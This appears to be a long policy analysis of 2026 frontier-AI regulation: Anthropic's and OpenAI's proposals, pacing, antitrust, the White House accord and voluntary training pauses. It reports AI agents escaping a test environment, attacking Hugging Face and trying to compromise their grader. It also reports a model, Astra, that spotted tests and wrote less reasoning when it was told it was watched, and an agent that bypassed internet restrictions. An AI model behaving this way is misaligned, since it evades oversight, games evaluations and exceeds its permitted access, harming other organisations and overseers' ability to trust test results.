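In June 2026, four months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models. Amodei made the case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company published a legislative framework alongside it. He still thought Congress moved far more slowly than AI and that earlier rules would probably have missed the real dangers, but he now called the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's summary of the framework, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

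Amodei based his proposal on aviation regulation. Frontier models would have to go through technical tests and audits, as airliners do, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

In the same week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first public model in the Mythos class. The Decoder noted that the company had filed a draft for a stock market listing earlier that month. No regulator yet had the power to check the release in the way Anthropic was asking for.

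### What Anthropic proposed

The framework is a set of recommendations, some with several options, rather than a draft bill. Anthropic (2026) wanted the rules to apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. California's computing threshold is ten times as high, but the framework's financial conditions would exempt small developers.

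These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would also have to tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days.

Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models, and publish a review that could disagree with the company about the danger. This requirement goes further than the Illinois compliance audit. The government could also rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

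Anthropic set out one way to give an agency power over unsafe models. The agency could act in four situations:

- the developer had not completed or published a required document or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer or the evaluator had found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working.

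The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic gave no percentage.

Anthropic also suggested ways to prevent abuse of this power. One is to make the agency go to court for every remedy, as does the draft bill that the company shared with members of Congress. Another is to limit the agency to the four grounds above, so that it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. That limit would suit an agency with few experts, but it would leave a good agency unable to act if its staff found a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed. Anthropic responds that a government body could eventually do the evaluating itself.

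All of these remedies concern the release or use of a model. An agency could not stop a developer from training one.

Anthropic wanted Congress to preempt state law only in the specific areas that a strong federal law covered, and to leave people's right to sue under state law intact. Even so, a federal law that met Anthropic's standard could weaken some state rules. Reporting is one of the areas Anthropic would let Congress take over, and New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, a fifth of the time Anthropic proposed.

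Anthropic added that policymakers could begin with a lighter version and revisit it as models improved. That plan needs Congress to act twice, which is a reason to be wary of it if Congress takes years to act.

### Should the labs have asked sooner?

Amodei's timetable casts some doubt on his claim that transparency was the right request until 2026. He wrote that AI would probably reach the level of his "country of geniuses" if it kept improving on trend for another year or two. If Congress takes several years to act, a law requested in June 2026 would normally arrive too late.

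He thought the public backlash and the new evidence had made policymakers "unusually open", and that a broad coalition might pass laws much faster than usual. That was possible, but a plan that depends on legislators moving faster than they ever have is riskier than one that gives them more time.

Some legislatures needed a longer head start than others. To have a power to block models in force by June 2026, lawmakers working at the speed of the EU AI Act would have had to begin in February 2021, before Anthropic had trained the first Claude. California passed its transparency law within a year, so at that speed it could have begun in mid-2025. If lawmakers wait for clear evidence before they start, a law can therefore follow fairly soon in Sacramento but can take years in Washington or Brussels.

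The disclosures Amodei had hoped would reveal the risks also had little time to do so. When he said transparency was not enough, only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force, and it was about five months old. The evidence he cited came from Anthropic's work on its own model, and the company could have published that evidence without any law.

His technical argument for waiting is weaker than his political one. Little in the June framework depends on what Mythos revealed. It names broad categories of risk, lets an outsider judge each model, and has an agency review the scope every year. Amodei himself had asked the Senate for mandatory tests in July 2023. Congress could also have given an early law an expiry date, so that it had to correct any mistakes. (Lawfare has criticised many state AI laws for lacking such sunset clauses.)

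Amodei argues that he could not have persuaded most policymakers in 2024, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 supports him. But the AI Now Institute accuses Anthropic of having "waffled" on the bill and says politicians "fell in line" with the industry's opposition. On that reading, Anthropic was partly responsible for the lack of support.

Amodei repeated the pattern in the June essay. He wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, which could require more aggressive rules, but that he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves". Three months later he called for limits on the rate of progress.

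### The employees' letter and the Hugging Face incident

During the summer, the Trump administration held back several models without publishing a safety standard. Fortune (2026) reported that it suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* predicted that until a standard existed, officials would refuse any lab's request to release a model as capable as Mythos.

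This gave the labs a commercial reason to want binding rules. A company can prepare for a published test, but it can't plan around decisions officials make case by case. The June framework would have required an agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

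Critics called the statement naive about China, an attempt at regulatory capture, or virtue signaling. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief saw merit in all of these criticisms. The last is strong against a company that claims it has no choice about its own speed, but the signatories were writing about the whole frontier, which no single company controls. The signatories also had a point about tools, because a government can't enforce a limit on the pace of development without an agreed way to measure it.

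OpenAI also had an accident that month. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their closed test environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some tried to compromise the system grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The damage was small, but OpenAI had lost control of its systems.

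Unlike the ambiguous results of the labs' own capability tests, a break-in at another company was easy for anyone to understand.

The incident also exposed gaps in Anthropic's month-old framework. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, so a power to block releases would not have prevented the attack. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report it. Anthropic's definition of a serious incident covered a loss of control that injured or killed someone, and deception of the developer under certain conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether interfering with a grader met those conditions. This supports Amodei's warning that rules written in advance miss real risks. But he wrote these rules after deciding that the risks were clear, so waiting had not solved the problem.

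### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned in December. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reporting, with obligations that depended on what a model could do.

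He also proposed requiring companies to promptly notify an organisation if a model got past its security without permission during development or testing and reached protected systems or information. This duty fits the Hugging Face case better than Anthropic's June definition does.

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes the announcement as a reversal. That description fits best on state law. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) had warned Newsom about a patchwork of state rules. Thirteen months later, it wanted states to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV. All four had already passed the legislature by then. Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety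 rules*.

The change on federal law was smaller. Lehane referred readers to a blueprint that OpenAI had published on 2 June. Khan (2026) points out that this was a day after a White House executive order on AI and in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders. The blueprint already called for mandatory testing, but it gave the government much less power than Anthropic's framework did.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 |
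|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | An independent evaluator, and perhaps later a government agency | The federal testing centre, plus assessors it certifies |
| When checks become mandatory | Within six months of enactment | Once the centre has enough expertise and capacity |
| If a check finds serious danger | The agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on a model in use | The centre recommends changes, and the developer decides what to do and publishes its response |
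| If a check isn't finished | The developer has broken the rules | The developer may release the model without penalty if the centre misses its deadline |
| State laws on the same risks | Remain unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Give way to a comprehensive federal law |

*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the request as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", but under OpenAI's blueprint a developer could deploy a model whatever the evaluators found. The exception for missed deadlines would protect companies from an agency that delays a model indefinitely, and OpenAI did want Congress to strengthen the centre first. But the exception might also matter a great deal, because it would apply most often when the government was weakest, and the centre was very short of money and staff.

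Lehane went beyond the blueprint on one subject, calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He said a lab that could not meet certain safety standards without slowing down should slow down. He did not say who would enforce this.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that in six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he thought every frontier developer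 should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

Lehane had written three days earlier that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", while Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. They were probably describing the same facts, because Lehane meant AI that improves itself without people and Amodei meant AI that does a growing share of the work.

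Amodei set out three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices, its training methods and its finished models. A company can do this alone. Anthropic committed to it immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They can discuss some standards without help, but limits on progress may need government mediation or a waiver from antitrust law.
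3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify them. Companies can't do this for them.

The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express. Their presence matters to the second step because no company will slow down for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating.

Amodei's plan for China doesn't match the urgency of his warning. He thought the United States should widen its lead over the next three to five years, which might make Beijing more willing to negotiate limits. If he is right about dangerous agents within a year, those talks would come years too late. He did suggest starting with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and possibly moving on to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

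He also defended his earlier opposition to a slowdown. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, and that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reply to anyone who wanted a pause in 2023 only for safety research, but a poor one to anyone who wanted to give governments more time. Legislators in 2023 didn't need a more capable model to start hiring testers or debating a bill, and Amodei lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

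He still thought a law binding all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to set the pace, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to agree on standards in the meantime. Three months after asking for binding rules, he was again relying partly on voluntary practice, for much the same reason as before.

Within hours, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had endorsed versions of the proposal, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese and American governments were much less receptive.

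Altman's promise is a good example of the race to the top, since a rival quickly adopted a practice that Anthropic had just announced. It is also another practice that requires a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea, but an endorsement commits their companies to less than a date or a limit would.

### Why the labs can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes Amodei's second step difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or restricting output, are automatically illegal, even if the motive is good. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason.

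An agreement to slow AI could fall into the stricter category, because competitors would be limiting how quickly they improve their products. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. A middle option would be a checkpoint. If a model could, for instance, break into software on its own, it would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer continued. Existing legal protection for joint research would only partly cover such arrangements.

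On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their case on public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day Lehane said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

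These are allegations, and a court may decide that agreeing with an essay is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Still, the case gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage further talks.

Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether the antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that may lawfully discuss how fast to develop products could easily start discussing prices or customers. Having an official present at these discussions would reduce that danger.

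Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself, so a company can't use it as an excuse for refusing to. But it does strengthen the argument that safety-focused labs need the state. Rivals may copy each other's practices, but they can't agree on a common limit without legal risk. A statute could impose that limit on all of them, and obeying it wouldn't be collusion.

### Do the rules suit the companies that wrote them?

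The most common objection to all these proposals is that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that protect their position. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process for generic drugs so costly that no generics reach the market. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain regulation that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks thinks this would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar argument about the plan to slow down.

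The financial thresholds address much of the complaint about startups. Anthropic's framework would apply to a company with little AI revenue only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. A hypothetical compliance cost of $10 million a year would be less than 1% of that company's research budget. Fortune also argues that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

The complaint about open models is harder to dismiss. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and no agency can recall the copies. An evaluator who judged the risk honestly would often be stricter with an open model than with an equally capable closed one. That may be right for safety, but it would also help companies that sell closed models, such as Anthropic. Lehane tried to answer this concern by insisting that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy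 by another name". But if an open model reaches the frontier, Congress will have to choose whether to treat it like other models or according to its risk.

Anthropic already does much of what it asked for, such as publishing a safety framework and regular risk reports, so the law would burden its rivals more. That would be true whether Anthropic was trying to capture its regulator, as critics suspect, or to turn good practice into law, so it can't show which explanation is right.

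Better evidence comes from the parts that could hurt Anthropic. A power to block releases would cover its own models, which it considers among the most dangerous in the world. Penalties would grow with its revenue, and it asked for no immunity from lawsuits in return for compliance. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably not have proposed these terms. By this test, OpenAI's blueprint looks more self-interested, because it would let developers make the final decision on every release and would remove state rules on the same risks. OpenAI does, however, also reject blanket immunity.

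A slowdown suits the leading companies better than their competitors, because if everyone slows by the same amount, the leaders stay ahead. Karnofsky thought the leader could propose a slowdown most credibly, but the leader also has the most to gain from preserving the current ranking.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that the industry should not regulate itself, however good its leaders' intentions. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. He expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient, and he has some reason to, since Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

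Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose severe fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, he expects the money to have to come from people invested in Anthropic's success. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

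The American Conservative adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. According to the magazine, Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, paying it $1 billion over five years.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In the same essay, Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and he had spent the summer asking for an agency that could block his company's products. Both men agree that voluntary oversight is weaker than legally required oversight, but they differ over what to do until the law requires it. An embedded evaluator without legal power can still see things that outsiders can't, and might report a Hugging Face attack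 sooner than the company would.

Karpf suggests, following Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could use its existing powers more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. A great advantage of this approach is that it needs no new law. But liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, and the labs' main fear is a first accident too large for any company to pay for.

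Anthropic's June framework has the best answers to Karpf's question about pay. It suggests that the industry could pay evaluators through a common fund, that the government could assign them at random, and that they might have to wait before taking a job with a company they had examined. Only a law could impose these conditions on every developer. Without one, Anthropic can revoke any authority the evaluators have over it, as a critic quoted by Karpf says of METR.

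## Mid-September to December 2026: Government responses and voluntary delays

President Trump responded to Amodei's first pacing essay in less than three days. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said in Ireland. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that later that month his vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

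The labs had predicted that government would be too slow. On this question it answered almost at once, and the answer was no.

Chinese reactions were also negative. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The complaint had some basis, because Amodei wanted the United States to use chip controls to widen its lead while also seeking China's cooperation.

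The New Indian Express analyses this tension with a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control, and how sure the players are that there is anything to win. In one of the four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei assumed that China would behave this way and wanted export controls to stop it. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as worse than it did before, and cutting off its chips doesn't have that effect.

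In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his second essay. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". A hotline wouldn't directly slow AI development, but if the model is right, a few calls about escaped agents might change Beijing's estimate of the danger.

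Washington was quicker to adopt the parts of Amodei's plan that hold China back. By the end of November it had new rules on remote access to chips, and Nvidia had suspended shipments to Southeast Asia because of them, according to Diario TI.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord is one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of protection:

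- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- independent outside auditors;
- oversight by the company's board.

Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That test would catch a model that attacks other companies against its developer's wishes, but not one that behaves recklessly because its developer wanted it to.

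The accord appears to have no legal force, and Trump described it as the industry regulating itself. The Biden White House also obtained unenforceable promises in July 2023, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets. The new accord usefully adds outside auditors and board oversight, but after three years of rapid progress in AI, the federal government was still asking for voluntary commitments.

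On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It will coordinate federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and religious groups, among others. El Cronista found that Trump had given the force no stated authority and no role in enforcing the accord. Accounts of its membership differ. El Cronista names a senior defence official and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, while *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names the vice president and the treasury secretary.

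Crowell & Moring cite reports that the force will deliver a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. Clayton has said the group will consider what Congress could do, and he pointed to finance, where regulators worked out risk models with the industry. His remarks are the closest anyone in the administration came to suggesting binding rules. But financial regulators had a strong negotiating position because they already had legal powers, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

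### What the November elections changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives them 55 senators and 256 representatives, though its totals omit one Senate seat and ten House seats. On those figures, overriding a veto would take 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives, close to Wiblin's estimate.

Voters did not clearly demand safety rules for frontier models. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, but people who object to a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills, a concern that a new power plant would address without making any model safer. Hashim still thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

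Oversight will change first, since Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas from January. House Democrats who lead committees have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Compliance is voluntary, but the deadline is shorter than the ordinary reporting deadline in any of the three state laws. The Review also considers Congress far less likely to override those laws.

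Several proposals for new federal law are under discussion. They come from Common Dreams (2026), from National Law Review and from Key4biz's *AI e data center, adesso cosa faranno i dem in USA?*

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist |
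| Six-principle framework | Senator Maria Cantwell, likely chair of the Commerce Committee | Enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal programme to assess the risks of advanced systems before companies distribute them |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy | Civil and criminal liability for operators, and sometimes developers, of agents involved in cyberattacks |
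| CLAIM Act (a discussion draft) | Representative Lori Trahan | A right to sue developers when AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | A halt to building large AI data centres until new safeguards exist |

Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. The Sanders–Casar ban is the least likely to pass, because it would need either the signature of a president who wants to win the AI race or the votes of dozens of Republicans who mostly agree with him to override a veto. National Law Review rates bills on children's online safety and chip export controls as the most likely to pass, but neither would limit what a frontier lab can build.

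Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) stresses that the election repealed nothing. For example, the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws and Trump's June order for voluntary reviews of frontier models are both still in place. But the new majority can decide what agencies are funded to do. For the federal testing centre (now called CAISSI), funding could matter more than a new statute, because a president will find it harder to veto a large spending bill over one agency's small budget than to veto a bill about AI. Congress could therefore start building expertise before it has the votes to grant new legal authority.

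### OpenAI's pauses

Meanwhile, the labs had begun to slow parts of their own work. Anthropic had promised a delay only in narrow circumstances in its February policy, and Karnofsky had argued that a lab pausing alone would probably help its competitors more than it helped safety.

OpenAI acted first. During the summer it found that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. When the testers told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

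The pause gave OpenAI time to look for evidence but didn't oblige it to do anything if the evidence was inconclusive. Anthropic had faced the same problem with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and added safeguards because it couldn't rule out danger. A law could settle this in advance by specifying who must prove what before a release.

A second pause followed in September. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, confirms that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so that it could do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI didn't say how large the cost was or how long the pause lasted. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an agent that had got past restrictions on internet access during training. The Associated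 Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Altman said in September that OpenAI now also writes a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and reward.) He argued that older company policies had focused on finished models and neglected what happens during development, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since most of the agents involved ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

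### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said Anthropic had suffered no incident and had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

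The company also delayed the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and postponed full internal use of one model. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of its capabilities work, according to Diario TI. By the end of November it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

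This is more than the February policy required, since neither of its two conditions for a delay seems to have applied. The Times of Israel opinion piece *A machine without a Sabbath* reports that on 10 November Anthropic told the securities regulator it had met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that Anthropic's own AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

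At that pace, six weeks of work produces what took more than eleven weeks a year earlier. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly a ninth to a quarter of that lead over China.

Competitors did not wait. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Diario TI notes that OpenAI had classified a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "high" for self-improvement.

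| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | Its biggest training run | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models |
| How long | A few weeks | OpenAI did not say in November | At least six weeks for pretraining |
| Why | Astra's skill at hacking | Safety and security work after agents misbehaved | Better security and alignment, with no incident |
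| Cost the company described | "Expensive", in Rodriguez's judgement | "A real competitive cost" | "Costly delays" |
| Who decides when to resume | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

### The five principles

Amodei announced the delay in an essay that was mainly about legislation. He proposed that Congress and other legislatures base their laws for frontier companies on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when it releases one, and report serious incidents.
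2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, under a system modelled on bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A much more capable new model could not help to improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except on safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
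5. **Pacing.** An agency, possibly CAISSI, would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first two principles close a gap in Anthropic's June framework, which gave an agency no power over training. In September Amodei had also considered limits on computing power. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh reads the second and fifth principles together as something close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a model because its safeguards lagged behind its abilities, even if it posed no immediate danger.

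Amodei wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also thought complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued. thezvi strongly agrees on both points. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds in the fifth principle, so nobody can yet tell whether that principle would have stopped any existing model.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal did not mention any role for government,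 though OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules less than three months earlier. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a shared way of comparing models.

### A 14-day wait and a 90-day wait

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the fourth principle. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei admits that this is much less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. He calls the company's measures experiments and says the 14-day period may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

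Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It limits how often a model can help build its successor, which then helps build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. If each generation were 10% (an invented figure) more capable than the last, capability would grow almost twelvefold in a year with a 14-day wait, 77% with a 60-day wait and 46% with a 90-day wait.

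Training a frontier model currently takes far longer than two weeks, so the 14-day rule is a small burden on Anthropic now. It would be a larger one if AI shortened the research cycle to weeks, which is also when a company would be most tempted to drop a voluntary rule. Neither wait limits how much models improve from one generation to the next. A lab could also keep using its older models for capabilities research during either wait, and those models might already be speeding up the work a great deal.

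If the law requires a wait only for a "much more capable" model, companies have a reason to release improvements in steps too small to trigger it. An agency could address this by measuring progress since the last model it cleared. Lawmakers would also have to separate capabilities work from safety work, which is difficult because a model that monitors its own reasoning more reliably may also be a better product.

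### Is the plan too weak?

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". He is probably right that the waiting periods alone wouldn't. The fifth principle could stop an acceleration if an agency set strict thresholds, but supporters can't claim that it would until someone proposes values for those thresholds.

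Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. Regulators would then give companies official approval while dangerous work continued. Astra's release had just shown how this could happen, since the model went on sale even though its evaluators could not tell whether it was safe.

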